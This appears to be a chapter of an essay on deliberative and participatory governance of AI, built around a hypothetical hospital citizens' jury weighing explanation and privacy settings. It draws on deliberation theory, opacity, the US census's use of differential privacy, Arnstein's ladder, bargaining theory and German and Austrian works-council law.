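In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders doubted that deliberation could be equal in an unequal society. Some people are better at making a case in the calm, general terms that deliberation rewards, and others are listened to less whatever they say. She drew on research into American juries, in which men and higher-status people tended to talk more. Jurors might believe they were following the best argument when they were deferring to whoever sounded most like an expert. Sanders wanted more room for testimony, in which people describe their own experience in their own words without having to say what would be best for everyone.

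Iris Marion Young argued in *Communication and the Other* (1996) that deliberation favours people who speak assertively, formally and dispassionately, and that this reflects the habits of privileged groups rather than the nature of reason. She recommended greeting, rhetoric and storytelling alongside argument. A former patient who cries as she describes how her employer learned about her depression may strike the jury as too emotional to be useful, but they need to hear her account because the hospital's table counts every exposure as the same harm. Young later used the term "internal exclusion" for this situation, in which a person is included in the discussion but the others do not take her seriously.

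The jury might also not believe her. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker used "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads listeners to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves, as might happen to a former psychiatric patient. Fricker's other category, hermeneutical injustice, arises when a society lacks the concepts a person needs to make sense of her experience. Her best-known example is sexual harassment before the term existed. Former patients may face a milder version of this problem. When a model's explanations reveal who was in its training data, nobody has stolen a file, so "data breach" does not describe what happened.

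Nancy Fraser made a more radical criticism of Habermas's early model of public debate, which he drew from the coffee houses and salons of the eighteenth century. Participants there, almost all of them educated men with property, set aside differences in status and argued as if they were equals. In *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990), Fraser argued that pretending to be equal usually helps the people who already have an advantage, because it makes the inequality harder to mention. She held that participatory parity, the ability to take part as peers, required removing large social inequalities. She later specified that parity requires people to have enough material resources to be independent and have a voice, and institutions to express equal respect for everyone.

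A hospital cannot meet those conditions by itself, but it can act on another of Fraser's ideas. She valued "subaltern counterpublics", in which members of subordinate groups develop their own view of their interests before they join the wider debate. Habermas later accepted that a society may contain many overlapping public spheres and admitted he had neglected those of poorer people. Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020), in *Public(s)-in-the-Loop*, apply this idea to algorithms and recommend bringing out the competing interests of different publics before choosing a measure of fairness. The hospital could let former patients meet by themselves for a day before they join the full jury. They might find that several of them share a worry each had thought too odd to raise.

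### What defenders reply

John Dryzek, a defender of deliberation, concedes that testimony, rhetoric and storytelling are acceptable as long as they do not coerce anyone and can connect a particular experience to a more general point. The second condition is needed because testimony alone cannot settle a trade-off. One jury member may tell a moving story about exposure and another about a heart condition that a doctor recorded by mistake, but the jury still has to choose a setting. Storytelling is also unequal, since some people are much better at it than others.

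Another reply is that the critics rely on the ideal they attack. Sanders objects when jurors defer to status, but such deference is a fault only if jurors ought to respond to reasons. Defenders can therefore use the rules of discourse to measure how far a meeting falls short, without expecting any meeting to satisfy them. This seems right, and it makes the criticisms useful, because each identifies a shortfall to look for. But the rules do not settle how large a shortfall is acceptable. If former patients had too little influence on the jury, the hospital could repeat the exercise, give the result less weight or accept it as better than a private decision by the developer. The last option is reasonable only if the jury gave former patients more influence than they would have had otherwise.

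### What researchers have measured

In 2003, Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published the Discourse Quality Index, which turns Habermas's standards into scores for individual speeches. Coders read a transcript and record whether anyone interrupted the speaker, how fully she justified her demand and whether she appealed to the common good. They also score her respect for other groups and opposing arguments, and her willingness to offer a compromise. The researchers developed the index on parliamentary debates, where it is largely settled in advance who may speak. Because the index scores only speeches, a juror who sat silent for four days would not lower the score. The original index also credited explicit reasons but not stories, the bias Young complained about.

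Marlène Gerber and colleagues used an updated version to study EuroPolis, a deliberative poll with participants from across the European Union. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, discuss the issues in small groups with briefing papers and moderators, and answer the same questionnaire again. EuroPolis participants changed their opinions more often when speakers gave reasons, as deliberative theorists would hope. But working-class participants were less likely to make high-quality contributions, which supports Knight and Johnson's concern about unequal abilities.

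Some of the best experimental evidence concerns gender. For *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker randomly assigned people to 94 groups of five. Each group had between zero and five women and decided either by majority or unanimously. It had to choose a principle for redistributing income, which would affect what its members earned in the experiment. The researchers found a substantial gender gap in how much people spoke and how influential others thought they were, but the gap disappeared in groups with few women that had to decide unanimously and in groups with many women that decided by majority.

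A plausible explanation is that majority rule gives power to the larger side, while unanimity requires a group to persuade even its smallest minority. If so, the two jurors with sensitive conditions would be more likely to be heard under a stricter decision rule than under a simple majority. However, this extrapolates from gender to illness, and unanimity would let any one of the 18 block a decision.

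Deliberative polls have produced more reassuring results. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn tested whether discussion groups moved towards the opinions of their socially advantaged members. They found no strong or regular tendency to do so across 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 polls. Fishkin invented the deliberative poll and has an interest in its success, but the sample is large.

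The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. People in a deliberative poll have a moderator and give their final answers privately, whereas Karpowitz and colleagues' participants had to reach a group decision. The studies also measured different things. Women could speak much less than men without any shift towards men's opinions if both started with similar views. An average across many issues could also hide domination on the few issues where advantaged people want something different from everyone else.

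The hospital's jury would have a facilitator, like a deliberative poll, but it would also have to reach a decision, so neither set of results applies to it directly. The hospital could easily collect its own evidence by recording speaking time and interruptions and by holding a secret ballot before and after the discussion. If former patients spoke half as much as ward patients, and opinion moved towards what ward patients had wanted at the start, the hospital would have reason to investigate. With only eight people in each group, it could not rule out chance, and the ward patients might have had better arguments.

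## When developers know far more than the people affected

The developer's engineer would have an advantage over the hospital's jurors even if they had equal speaking time, because she knows how her team trained the model, which tests it failed and which settings the company tried and abandoned. The jurors would have to rely on what others told them, and most of them could not check it.

### Three kinds of opacity

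The management scholars Buhmann and Fieseler (2021), in *Tackling the Grand Challenge of Algorithmic Opacity Through Principled Robust Action*, point out that companies close some systems to outsiders for strategic reasons, while other systems defeat outsiders, and sometimes specialists, because of how they work. In related writing they name three kinds of opacity. Strategic opacity is deliberate secrecy. Expert opacity arises when specialists understand a system and laypeople don't. True opacity means that even the developers cannot fully account for what the system does. Each needs a different remedy:

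| Kind of opacity | Example from the hospital | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | The company has tested its explanations for leaks but won't share the results | A contract, regulator or court that compels it to | A course in machine learning for jurors |
| Expert | The company hands over 400 pages of test results | Plain summaries, and an adviser who works for the jurors | Another 400 pages |
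| True | Nobody knows why the model gives some kidney patients such low scores | Repeated testing, monitoring on the ward, or a simpler model | Publishing the code |

A company has an incentive to pass off strategic opacity (the first kind) as technical opacity (the third), because being unable to explain a system sounds better than refusing to. It can also hide something by disclosing too much, and if that happened here, the 400 pages are strategic opacity too. The hospital could ask whether anyone at the company already has the answer. If someone does, the remedy is for the company to disclose it.

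True opacity is a serious problem for the most advanced models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has shifted substantially from trying mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey also reports a growing concern that models do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, states that the behaviour of general-purpose models is often difficult to predict "even for developers".

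The ward model is far smaller than these systems, and the hospital could insist on one simple enough for a specialist to follow. Using a large language model to turn each score into a friendly paragraph would bring back true opacity, because the paragraph might give plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the score.

Teaching cannot give a four-day jury knowledge that nobody has yet, so Buhmann and Fieseler want debate to continue while a system is in use. They doubt that rigid certification could keep up with systems that change quickly. They also observe that groups harmed by an algorithm often don't know it. For example, a kidney patient with a wrongly low score will not complain about a long wait for a nurse if she thinks everyone waits that long.

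### Dividing the work of deliberation

Buhmann and Fieseler test a process against three principles. Participation means people who might suffer from a system have equal access to the places where others discuss it. Comprehension means they get all the necessary information about the issue, the proposed solutions and the likely consequences. Multivocality means they can voice concerns, exchange arguments freely and revise their positions. A public code repository does reasonably well on the first two, since anyone can read it, but badly on the third, because experts dominate the discussion.

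They doubt that any single forum can satisfy all three principles when knowledge is so unequal. Their answer is distributed deliberation, in which expert bodies, mini-publics and the wider public do different parts of the work and pass their results on:

| From | To | What it passes on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert bodies | The wider public | Assessments of systems, and proposed tools and policies | "Setting E exposes about four former patients in 10,000" |
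| The wider public | Mini-publics | Moral concerns and questions about the public good | "Why is a hospital sharing our records with a company at all?" |
| The wider public | Expert bodies | Scrutiny, new problems from daily use, and resistance | Families report that night staff ignore low scores |
| Mini-publics | The wider public | Translations of expert findings, alternative assessments, and issues for the media to take up | A four-page report on what each setting would mean for patients |

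Mini-publics also judge whether the division of labour is justified. *Deliberative elitism?*, an article by political theorist Alfred Moore on which this model draws, calls this task "metadeliberation". The hospital's jury might decide, for example, that the choice of how to count harm should not have been left to the experts.

There is some evidence that a mini-public's conclusions can influence people who did not take part. *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference* reports that telling an electorate what a consensus conference had concluded was enough to shift opinion on several policies. This is encouraging if voters treated the result as good evidence, but less so if they would have followed any official-sounding panel. The philosopher Cristina Lafont fears such deference, and argues that mini-publics may become a shortcut around public debate, with a few informed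 citizens deciding what everyone else should think.

### When outsiders have reason to accept expert conclusions

Non-experts can judge experts rather than defer to them blindly. In *Three Models of Democratic Expertise*, Moore (2020) describes outside cues they can use, such as credentials, track records and conflicts of interest, but thinks these are rarely enough and that people also need to engage with the claims to some extent. He borrows the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to speak a field's language without being able to do its work. A juror with a little of this ability could ask an engineer which attacks her team ran, and notice if she answered a different question.

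Jurors who can't follow the experts' reasoning can still ask how the experts treated one another. Moore proposes that an expert body vote twice. First, a majority must support the conclusion. Then the dissenters must confirm that the others took their objections seriously and that they had a real chance to prevent the decision. Suppose nine privacy experts split seven to two over whether setting E exposes only four people in 10,000. If the two dissenters think the figure is too low but confirm they got a proper hearing, outsiders have better grounds for relying on it than if all nine had agreed after a short meeting. *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, which calls this "deliberative acceptance", argues that demanding unanimity harms scientific deliberation, which benefits from a minority the others cannot dismiss.

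This assurance depends on how the nine were selected. If all of them had built similar products, even the dissenters might share a blind spot. Miller and Pinto treat influence over the creation of knowledge as a limited good that a community must distribute fairly. On this view, the hospital's former patients should get to nominate an expert and commission some of the tests, since the developer has already chosen many of them.

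Moore's remaining conditions require that outsiders have the power to influence what the experts discuss, contest their conclusions and withdraw support. Moore argues in *Critical Elitism* that expert authority depends on "live possibilities for protest, opposition and scrutiny". If the developer would install setting E whatever the jury thought of the experts' figures, the jury's acceptance of those figures would mean very little.

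### Keeping industry out of the mini-public

In Buhmann and Fieseler's model, companies have an active role in the expert bodies because they know the most, but they are excluded from mini-publics wherever possible. This follows Moore's advice to exclude "partisans", people who come to represent an organised interest. Moore explains that the usual reason is that well-organised interests would otherwise overwhelm people who have no organisation behind them.

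There is a strong case for keeping the developer off the jury. Its engineer could answer every technical question immediately, and after two days the other jurors would probably turn to her out of habit. She can appear as a witness instead.

The rule also disadvantages patients, though, because their associations are organised interests too. Moore's own example is the AIDS activists who learned enough science to challenge the design of drug trials. Researchers listened partly because the activists threatened to stop cooperating with the trials. A strict ban on partisans would exclude such people along with the developer, leaving former patients represented only by whoever the lottery selected. The ban would weaken patients more than the developer, which still has a seat among the experts and controls the model. If the hospital bars patients' associations from the jury, it should at least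 give them a place on the expert body.

Buhmann and Fieseler also apply the rule loosely. They use "mini-public" for citizen panels but also for think tanks, interest groups and working groups at bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, many of whose members work in the technology industry. These groups may do useful work, but a former patient does not have an equal chance of getting a seat on them.

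### Whether the division preserves equality

Symmetric participation requires that anyone affected be able to question any claim. Distributed deliberation doesn't meet this requirement inside the expert body, where jurors have no seat and couldn't follow much of the argument if they did. Its defenders would answer that equality should be judged across the whole system. They would add that experts know as little about life on the ward as jurors know about membership inference, so each group needs the other's knowledge.

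This answer works only if information also flows from the jury to the experts. Suppose the experts report how many former patients an attacker could identify, and the jury replies that it wants patients with HIV diagnoses counted separately from those with broken wrists. If the experts must redo the work, the jurors keep a weaker but real form of equality, the power to reopen a question. If the experts can refuse by calling the choice of measure "technical", the jurors can only react to choices that others have made.

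Timing is another weakness. Buhmann and Fieseler expect experts to contribute most during design and the wider public to contribute most once a system is in use, though they make exceptions for matters such as discriminatory variables and let mini-publics take part at every stage. But an explanation setting depends heavily on early decisions, above all whether the developer trains the model privately. Once the system is in use, changing that decision means training a new model. For this trade-off, the jury therefore has to meet before training starts, when the developer has the least to show it.

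### Tools that narrow the gap

Witnesses who disagree can reveal things that jurors would not know to ask about. If the developer's engineer puts the exposure from setting E at four in 10,000 and a privacy researcher puts it at 12 in 10,000, the jury can ask both what test would change their minds, and then request it. Rountree (2021) found that members of two Oregon citizen panels handled this kind of dispute by judging expert claims on a shared standard of whether anyone could verify them. This standard is a sensible defence against salesmanship, but it may disadvantage a former patient who is afraid of her ex-husband, because she can't verify what he might do.

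Staging a disagreement also has risks. Calling one witness for each side makes a question look evenly balanced even when nearly every specialist agrees, and Moore notes that some interests dispute an expert consensus to create doubt. Experts also hide real disagreements. Moore cites economists who privately admitted reservations about trade policy that they would not express in public. The hospital could ask its witnesses to write a joint statement of what they agree on before they argue about the rest.

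An independent technical adviser, unlike a witness, can sit with jurors throughout. Independence matters because, as Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency*, detailed disclosure gives laypeople too much technical information and too little explanation of it, so they come to depend on intermediaries. Governments often hire these intermediaries from the companies that build the tools, and Pamuk concludes that transparency can then mainly empower AI experts. The hospital could let jurors choose their adviser from several candidates and set aside the fee in advance, so that nobody could withdraw it after an awkward question.

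An option simulator lets participants change a setting or an assumption and see the consequences. Using the hospital's invented figures, a juror could test what happens if attackers are three times as good at exploiting setting E as expected from the tests. E would then expose 72 former patients instead of 24, and moving to it from setting D would help only about 30 patients for each extra exposure instead of 111. A juror who requires at least 50 patients helped per extra exposure would switch from E to D. Jurors could see this in seconds without understanding how an attack works. But they can change only what the simulator's builders made adjustable, and a simulator that doesn't let them vary the severity of harm would have the same fault as the hospital's original table.

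Pottle argues in *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation* that even very fair rules of debate do not cure hermeneutical injustice when the concepts in use mostly reflect the perspectives of advantaged groups. "Privacy loss" and "utility", for example, are engineers' terms. If former patients wrote part of the briefing book, it might include a chapter on who in a small town would recognise whom.

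### What happened when novices deliberated about a public system

Most explanations of AI systems are made for one person, but a jury has to understand a system together. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations made for groups with 43 people in Austria who had no expertise in machine learning. Thirty-one met in eight groups of three to five, and 12 took part alone. Some were job-seekers, some worked with job-seekers, and others had no direct stake.

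Their subject was a real system a company had built for Austria's public employment agency. It estimated each job-seeker's chance of finding work, and counsellors would have used this estimate to help decide what support to offer. The agency never used the system live and put it on hold in 2021 after objections about privacy.

The researchers wrote 36 questions and answers about the system and printed each on a separate sheet. The sheets were written at three levels of detail and covered the system's data, its technical details, how staff would use it and why the agency wanted it. Participants began with a mock newspaper article and four basic sheets and could ask for any of the others. They then answered four factual questions about a fictional job-seeker called Harald, such as whether he could appeal. Finally, the groups had ten minutes to decide whether the agency should use the system.

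Seven of the eight groups voted against the system. Ten of the 12 people who worked alone opposed it at the end, up from eight at the start. In one group, a social counsellor who had been in favour turned against it after reading that it scored women lower than men and counted caring duties against women only. Two colleagues who had supported the system also ended up opposing it.

People working alone averaged about 3.2 correct answers out of four on the factual questions, compared with 2.2 for people in groups. Several individuals calculated Harald's exact score, but no group did. The comparison is not entirely fair, because 11 of the 12 individuals had been to university and only about half of the group members had. People who worked alone said they missed hearing other views, and Schmude and colleagues recommend combining the two formats. The hospital could easily do this by giving jurors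 a morning alone with the material before they discuss it.

The results for job-seekers are more worrying. The eight people in the two job-seeker groups averaged 1.5 correct answers, slightly below the 1.7 or so expected from random guessing. One gave up on a question, saying "I'm too stupid for that." Another compared the sheets to letters from a court, in which she understood every word but not the overall meaning. In one of these groups, three of the five members privately supported the system just after their group had rejected it. The people with the most at stake therefore benefited least from explanations designed for novices. A group of job trainers who knew and trusted each other answered every question correctly, which suggests that confidence and familiarity mattered as well as the text.

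Only one group, made up of retired volunteers, approved the system. They had paid little attention to how it weighed people's characteristics, and some remarked that it would not affect them. One agreed to the group's verdict but said, "I say 'yes' but I'm leaning towards 'no'." Schmude and colleagues suggest that someone in a group could deliberately take the opposing side.

Participants found it especially important to know how the system weighed each characteristic and why the agency wanted the system. Their interest in the agency's reasons fits Pamuk's argument that the public needs justifications as well as technical descriptions. Explaining the weights may not be possible for other systems. The Austrian system was a logistic regression, a simple formula with one weight for each characteristic, so a sheet of paper could show exactly how much being a woman lowered a score. A large neural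 network has no single weight for each characteristic. The study therefore shows how well novices can cope with expert opacity when there is no true opacity, and some of them still struggled.

### Needing information to decide about information

A dispute about explanation and privacy is circular because jurors need information about the system to decide how much information anyone may have. To judge setting A, jurors would want to see an example of the past cases it prints for patients, but a real example would expose a former patient before the jurors had decided whether that was acceptable. An attacker could also use a report on which diseases are easiest to detect in the training data to decide where to look. Somebody has to decide what the jury sees first, and if the developer does, it has already settled part of the question.

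Former patients' privacy is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because much of the information jurors need contains no individual records. This is largely true of the public explanations that Lazar calls for, and of the points on which Pamuk wants officials to justify a whole system: what its designers set it to optimise, how well they trained it to do so, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. The developer may still object on commercial grounds, but the obstacle is then strategic opacity, which patients' privacy does not justify.

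Staged disclosure deals with some of what remains. An independent chair should release material to jurors in order from least to most revealing, because nobody can take a disclosure back. Jurors take a provisional vote after the first stage and ask for more only if it could change the result. For example, the juror who requires 50 patients helped for each person exposed prefers E to D as long as E exposes fewer than about eight former patients in 10,000. She only needs to learn from someone she trusts whether the true figure is below eight, and doesn't need to see the attack itself.

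That trusted person could carry out a confidential review, inspecting the model, the records and the test results in a secure room and publishing the conclusions and methods but not the material. Courts already handle trade secrets in a similar way. Moore offers an argument for some privacy, which is that experts who know laypeople are watching may do what looks proper to those laypeople instead of what works best. But confidential review again requires jurors to trust someone. Two reviewers would be better than one, with former patients nominating the second. The confidentiality agreement should let each reviewer announce that the developer had withheld something.

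Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, would let jurors work with realistic examples themselves. A few cases invented by a clinician would be enough to show what setting A's printouts look like, at no risk to anyone. Testing how the system behaves takes thousands of records. Software usually generates these by learning from real records, which it can then leak. The developer could make the generator differentially private, but that would still use up some of the privacy protection. If it used an ε of 1 for the jury's data and later trained the model at an ε of 3, simple addition gives a total of 4. An observer who began 50 per cent certain that a person was in the data could then reach 98 per cent certainty, compared with 95 per cent without the jury's data. As in private training, the noise would most affect rare diseases, which the jury most needs to examine.

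### How the US Census Bureau set its privacy loss

The US Census Bureau faced a version of this problem when it chose ε for the 2020 census. States use census figures to draw voting districts, and the federal government uses them to distribute money, so errors in them harm people. The law also requires the Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. In 2010 it protected them mainly by swapping some households' records between places, and it kept the swapping rate secret.

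The Bureau later attacked its own published tables from 2010. It reconstructed a record for every resident, matched the records to commercial data and confirmed the identities of 52 million people, about 17 per cent of the population. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that guessing could explain much of the reconstruction's success. The Bureau considered the threat real and decided to use differential privacy, which also let it publish the method and the value of ε.

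In October 2019 the US Census Bureau released demonstration data, which showed what the 2010 figures would have looked like under the new method with a total ε of 6. Anyone could compare these figures with the published ones for a town they knew, without access to the confidential records. The results alarmed many data users. Errors came both from the added noise and from the Bureau's adjustments to the noisy tables, which removed negative counts and made the totals agree. These adjustments tended to lower the counts for large places and raise them for small ones. Demographers, local officials and tribal representatives warned that such errors could distort research, planning and funding.

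The Bureau revised its method and released more demonstration files, including one from April 2021 that used an ε of 12.2. Christopher Kenny and colleagues analysed that release in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021) and found that it tended to undercount racially and politically mixed areas. Alabama had already sued to stop the Bureau from using the method, but a panel of three federal judges denied its request in June 2021.

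That same month, the Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of its own senior officials, set the final value for the redistricting data at 19.61, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. Under the formula for pure differential privacy, that would let an observer's odds grow by a factor of up to about 330 million. The real protection was better, because the Bureau spread the total across many tables and levels of geography, and an attacker would have to combine all of them perfectly to reach that limit. Still, 19.61 is far above the values near 1 that theorists usually prefer.

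The consultation led the Bureau to fix faults that outsiders had found and to raise ε in response to their complaints. But mostly people who wanted accuracy could use the demonstration data. A county planner could open the file and see that her county had lost 300 residents, but no comparable file showed a mother in a small town how easily someone could work out her child's race and age. Improvements in the method make the 2019 and 2021 values of ε hard to compare directly, but the change between April and June 2021 favoured the side that was organised and had better evidence. Former patients could lose out in the same way if the hospital's simulator showed explanations in vivid detail and exposure only as a number.

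In *Differential Perspectives* (2022), danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy draw on ethnographic fieldwork to argue that the dispute was about more than the size of the errors. Census figures had always contained mistakes, estimates and deliberate swaps, but the Bureau published them as exact counts and many people used them as facts. Differential privacy made the uncertainty visible. Data users compared the demonstration files with the 2010 tables, which they treated as accurate even though the Bureau had altered them too, by an amount it would not reveal. Some users therefore saw a more open method as an attack on good data. Boyd and Sarathy conclude that technical repairs and clearer communication would not restore trust without a new shared understanding of what census data are.

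Their analysis helps explain why publishing ε did not settle the argument, although it does not show which value the Bureau should have chosen. The hospital's jurors could make the same mistake as the data users if they compared a noisy explanation with an "exact" one, because even the exact one describes an uncertain model and records that contain errors. The hospital would do better to show them the errors in its records on the first day, before anyone proposes adding noise.

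## When developers hold the power to decide

Jurors who understand a system may still be unable to change it. Suppose the hospital's jury sees every test result, chooses its own adviser and votes 15 to 3 for setting F, the privately trained model. The developer installs setting A instead, because retraining would cost too much. More briefing papers would not have helped the jurors, since the company controlled the software and the hospital had promised only to listen to them.

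### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods. The examples on the right apply the ladder to the hospital:

| Rung | Arnstein's group | What it might look like at the hospital |
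|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Patients run the body that commissions the model |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Patients hold most of the seats on a board that chooses the setting |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Patients and managers decide together, under rules neither side can change alone |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Patients advise, and managers judge the advice |
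| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | A survey |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | A leaflet |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Classes to help patients "feel comfortable with AI" |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | An advisory board whose names appear on the launch poster |

In Arnstein's example of therapy, a hospital doctor in Pennsylvania sent a seriously ill baby home, and the baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to the local community agency, its board invited him to childcare sessions instead of investigating the hospital.

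The 15–3 vote was placation on Arnstein's ladder, however well the jurors argued, because the developer and the hospital kept the right to decide. Arnstein admits that the ladder is a simplification and that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. At the hospital, for example, ward patients and former patients want different things. If ward patients took control and chose setting A, they would reach the top of the ladder but leave former patients worse off than before.

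### Six points of control

A procedure can be on different rungs at different points. The earliest point is the decision whether to build the system at all. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Recentering Validity Considerations through Early-Stage Deliberations Around AI and Policy Design*, describe a child welfare tool that predicted whether a child would eventually be placed outside the home, while the staff using it had to judge whether the child was in immediate danger. They want frontline workers, community members and policymakers to meet developers before such a tool is built, but they leave open what would give these meetings "sufficient teeth". Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, note that people invited into AI design often cannot reject the system. If the hospital has already signed the contract, it can only inform its jurors about this first decision.

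Next, somebody writes the list of options. Arnstein reports that survey after survey found poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them did not know what else they could have asked for. They might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known free health insurance was possible. At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked for a show of hands on whether people wanted a health clinic and offered this as proof of participation. A hospital that left setting F off the list would limit jurors' choices in a similar way. Jurors rise above consultation at this step only if they can add their own options.

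Third, the organizer can keep power by controlling who is invited and whether the process continues. Arnstein describes officials who gave a few board seats to hand-picked poor residents, whom the other members could easily outvote. A lottery prevents hand-picking, but the hospital still controls participation if it can cancel the jury halfway through.

Money is the fourth, and Philadelphia shows how much it can matter. The city wrote a Model Cities application of more than 400 pages and asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The leaders threatened a protest, won a couple of weeks to review it, and gained a share of the power in place of their advisory role. The residents' organisation got five of the 11 seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own organisers and planners. The city's planning agency could not send a plan to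 the city council until the residents had reviewed it and both sides had negotiated their differences. This was a partnership, though federal law left the council with the final veto.

Fifth, developers can decide what a recommendation means. Suppose the jury recommends "similar past cases, as long as nobody can recognise them". The developer might think deleting names is enough, while the woman with the rare disease meant something much stricter. If the developer alone settles the meaning, the jury has only been consulted. The jury could instead appoint three members to approve or reject the finished setting. Tech Policy Press' *Participatory AI* recommends that participation target specific models, standards, regulations or deployments, which also makes it easier to check whether anything changed.

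Finally, a developer can reverse the decision with a software update, undoing four days of deliberation. In *The urban right to AI*, a thesis based on studies in Montréal, Mushkani (2026) argues that cities should periodically re-commission the AI systems that affect public space. The hospital's contract could likewise require a new hearing every two years and the jury's consent to any update that exposes more former patients.

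### Fair bargaining

Organisations rarely hand over these points of control unprompted, so much depends on bargaining. Arnstein found that only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities had shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those had done so under pressure from residents.

In *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas treats compromise as appropriate when a proposal affects people's interests in different ways and no shared interest or agreed ranking of values can settle the matter. Bargainers may use threats and promises, so better arguments cannot cancel out differences in power. Habermas therefore requires that the deal leave every party better off than no deal would, and that no one free-ride or put in more than they get out. The parties also need equal opportunities to influence one another, so that every interest has an equal chance of prevailing, and the bargaining rules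 need a moral justification.

Equal influence is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because each side's influence depends on what it can do if the talks fail. Suppose the developer wants to train on former patients' records, and an association of former patients can offer public support and help in correcting errors. A deal would be worth £100,000 a year, to be divided between the company's profit and protection for former patients. (Putting a price on protection is crude, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) Suppose too that the two sides split equally whatever the deal adds to what they would have without it, as the mathematician John Nash's bargaining theory implies when value is freely transferable.

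| If there is no deal | Developer's fallback | Former patients' fallback | Added by a deal | Developer's share | Former patients' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer uses the records anyway | £80,000 | £0 | £20,000 | £90,000 | £10,000 |
| Former patients veto the use of their records | £30,000 | £0 | £70,000 | £65,000 | £35,000 |
| The law requires private training | £40,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 | £55,000 | £45,000 |

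In the first row, the developer can go ahead alone and lose only £20,000 to complaints and bad publicity, so it has little reason to concede anything. Both sides gain from the deal, but former patients get a tenth of the value. A veto means the developer would have to buy worse data elsewhere if there were no deal, which more than triples the former patients' share even though nobody argues better or speaks for longer.

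With these figures, the legal default helps former patients even more than the veto does, because it gives them some protection if there is no deal, whereas the veto only takes something away from the developer. But if the developer had no other source of data, its fallback under a veto would be zero and each side would get £50,000.

The negotiation excludes the ward patients, who could lose the model altogether if a veto ended the talks. A bargain between the developer and former patients would therefore not satisfy Habermas even if the two had equal power. Ward patients would also need to take part, or a deadlock would have to go to someone required to consider their interests.

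### Unions and works councils

Workers have bargained over technology for longer than patients have. Data & Society (2023) traces participatory design to Scandinavia in the 1970s, where trade unions worked with researchers to shape factory conditions. In one of the earliest projects, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard helped the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union study the systems its members' employers were planning. The union then negotiated agreements that gave workers information about new computer systems and a say in them. In the 1980s, researchers and Nordic graphic workers' unions worked together in the UTOPIA project to design newspaper production tools around the workers' skills.

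*Participatory AI* (2025) proposes extending this tradition to AI. But the early projects combined design methods with unions that could negotiate and strike, and a company can easily adopt the methods without the unions. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila warn in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* that participatory design can reinforce power imbalances even when the designers mean well.

German law gives some employees more say. Employees in private companies can elect a works council, and section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives it a right of co-determination over technology that monitors their behaviour or performance. The employer needs the council's agreement, and an arbitration board decides if the two sides cannot agree, according to Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*. The statute refers to equipment intended for monitoring, but Noerr's *Can the works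 council act as an employer?* explains that the Federal Labour Court requires only that the equipment be suitable for monitoring. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, reports that courts have applied the right to an Outlook calendar and an Excel spreadsheet.

If a private German company ran the hospital, its works council would probably have a say in the ward model, because the software could log how quickly each nurse responds to a high score. The council could insist that managers never see individual response times. It could not use this right to decide how much privacy former patients lose or what explanation a ward patient receives.

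Section 80(3) also gives works councils the right to call in experts, and since a 2021 reform the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a council must assess AI to do its job. The employer has to pay, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). The two sides still have to agree on details such as who the expert is and what the work will cost. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 26(7) will also require employers to inform workers' representatives before using such a system at work.

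Employers want to narrow co-determination, which they find too slow and sometimes too far-reaching, according to Tageblatt's *Arbeitgeber* (2026). The law firm Luther complains that some works councils obstruct software just to exercise their rights. In December 2026, unions and employers agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on the role of co-determination, as *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports. Co-determination already has limits. Albrecht (2026), in *LAG Köln*, describes a ruling that an arbitration board set up for an AI-driven restructuring cannot also decide on introducing the AI systems if one side objects.

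Austrian law comes closer to a veto. Under section 96 of the Labour Constitution Act, an employer needs a works agreement to use control systems that affect human dignity, according to Eurofound's *Austria* (2023). If there is no agreement, an Austrian employer must therefore do without the system, while a German employer might still get a favourable ruling from the arbitration board.

### The Platform Work Directive

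The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers people who get work through apps. The EU has about 43 million of them, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Most have nothing like a German works council.

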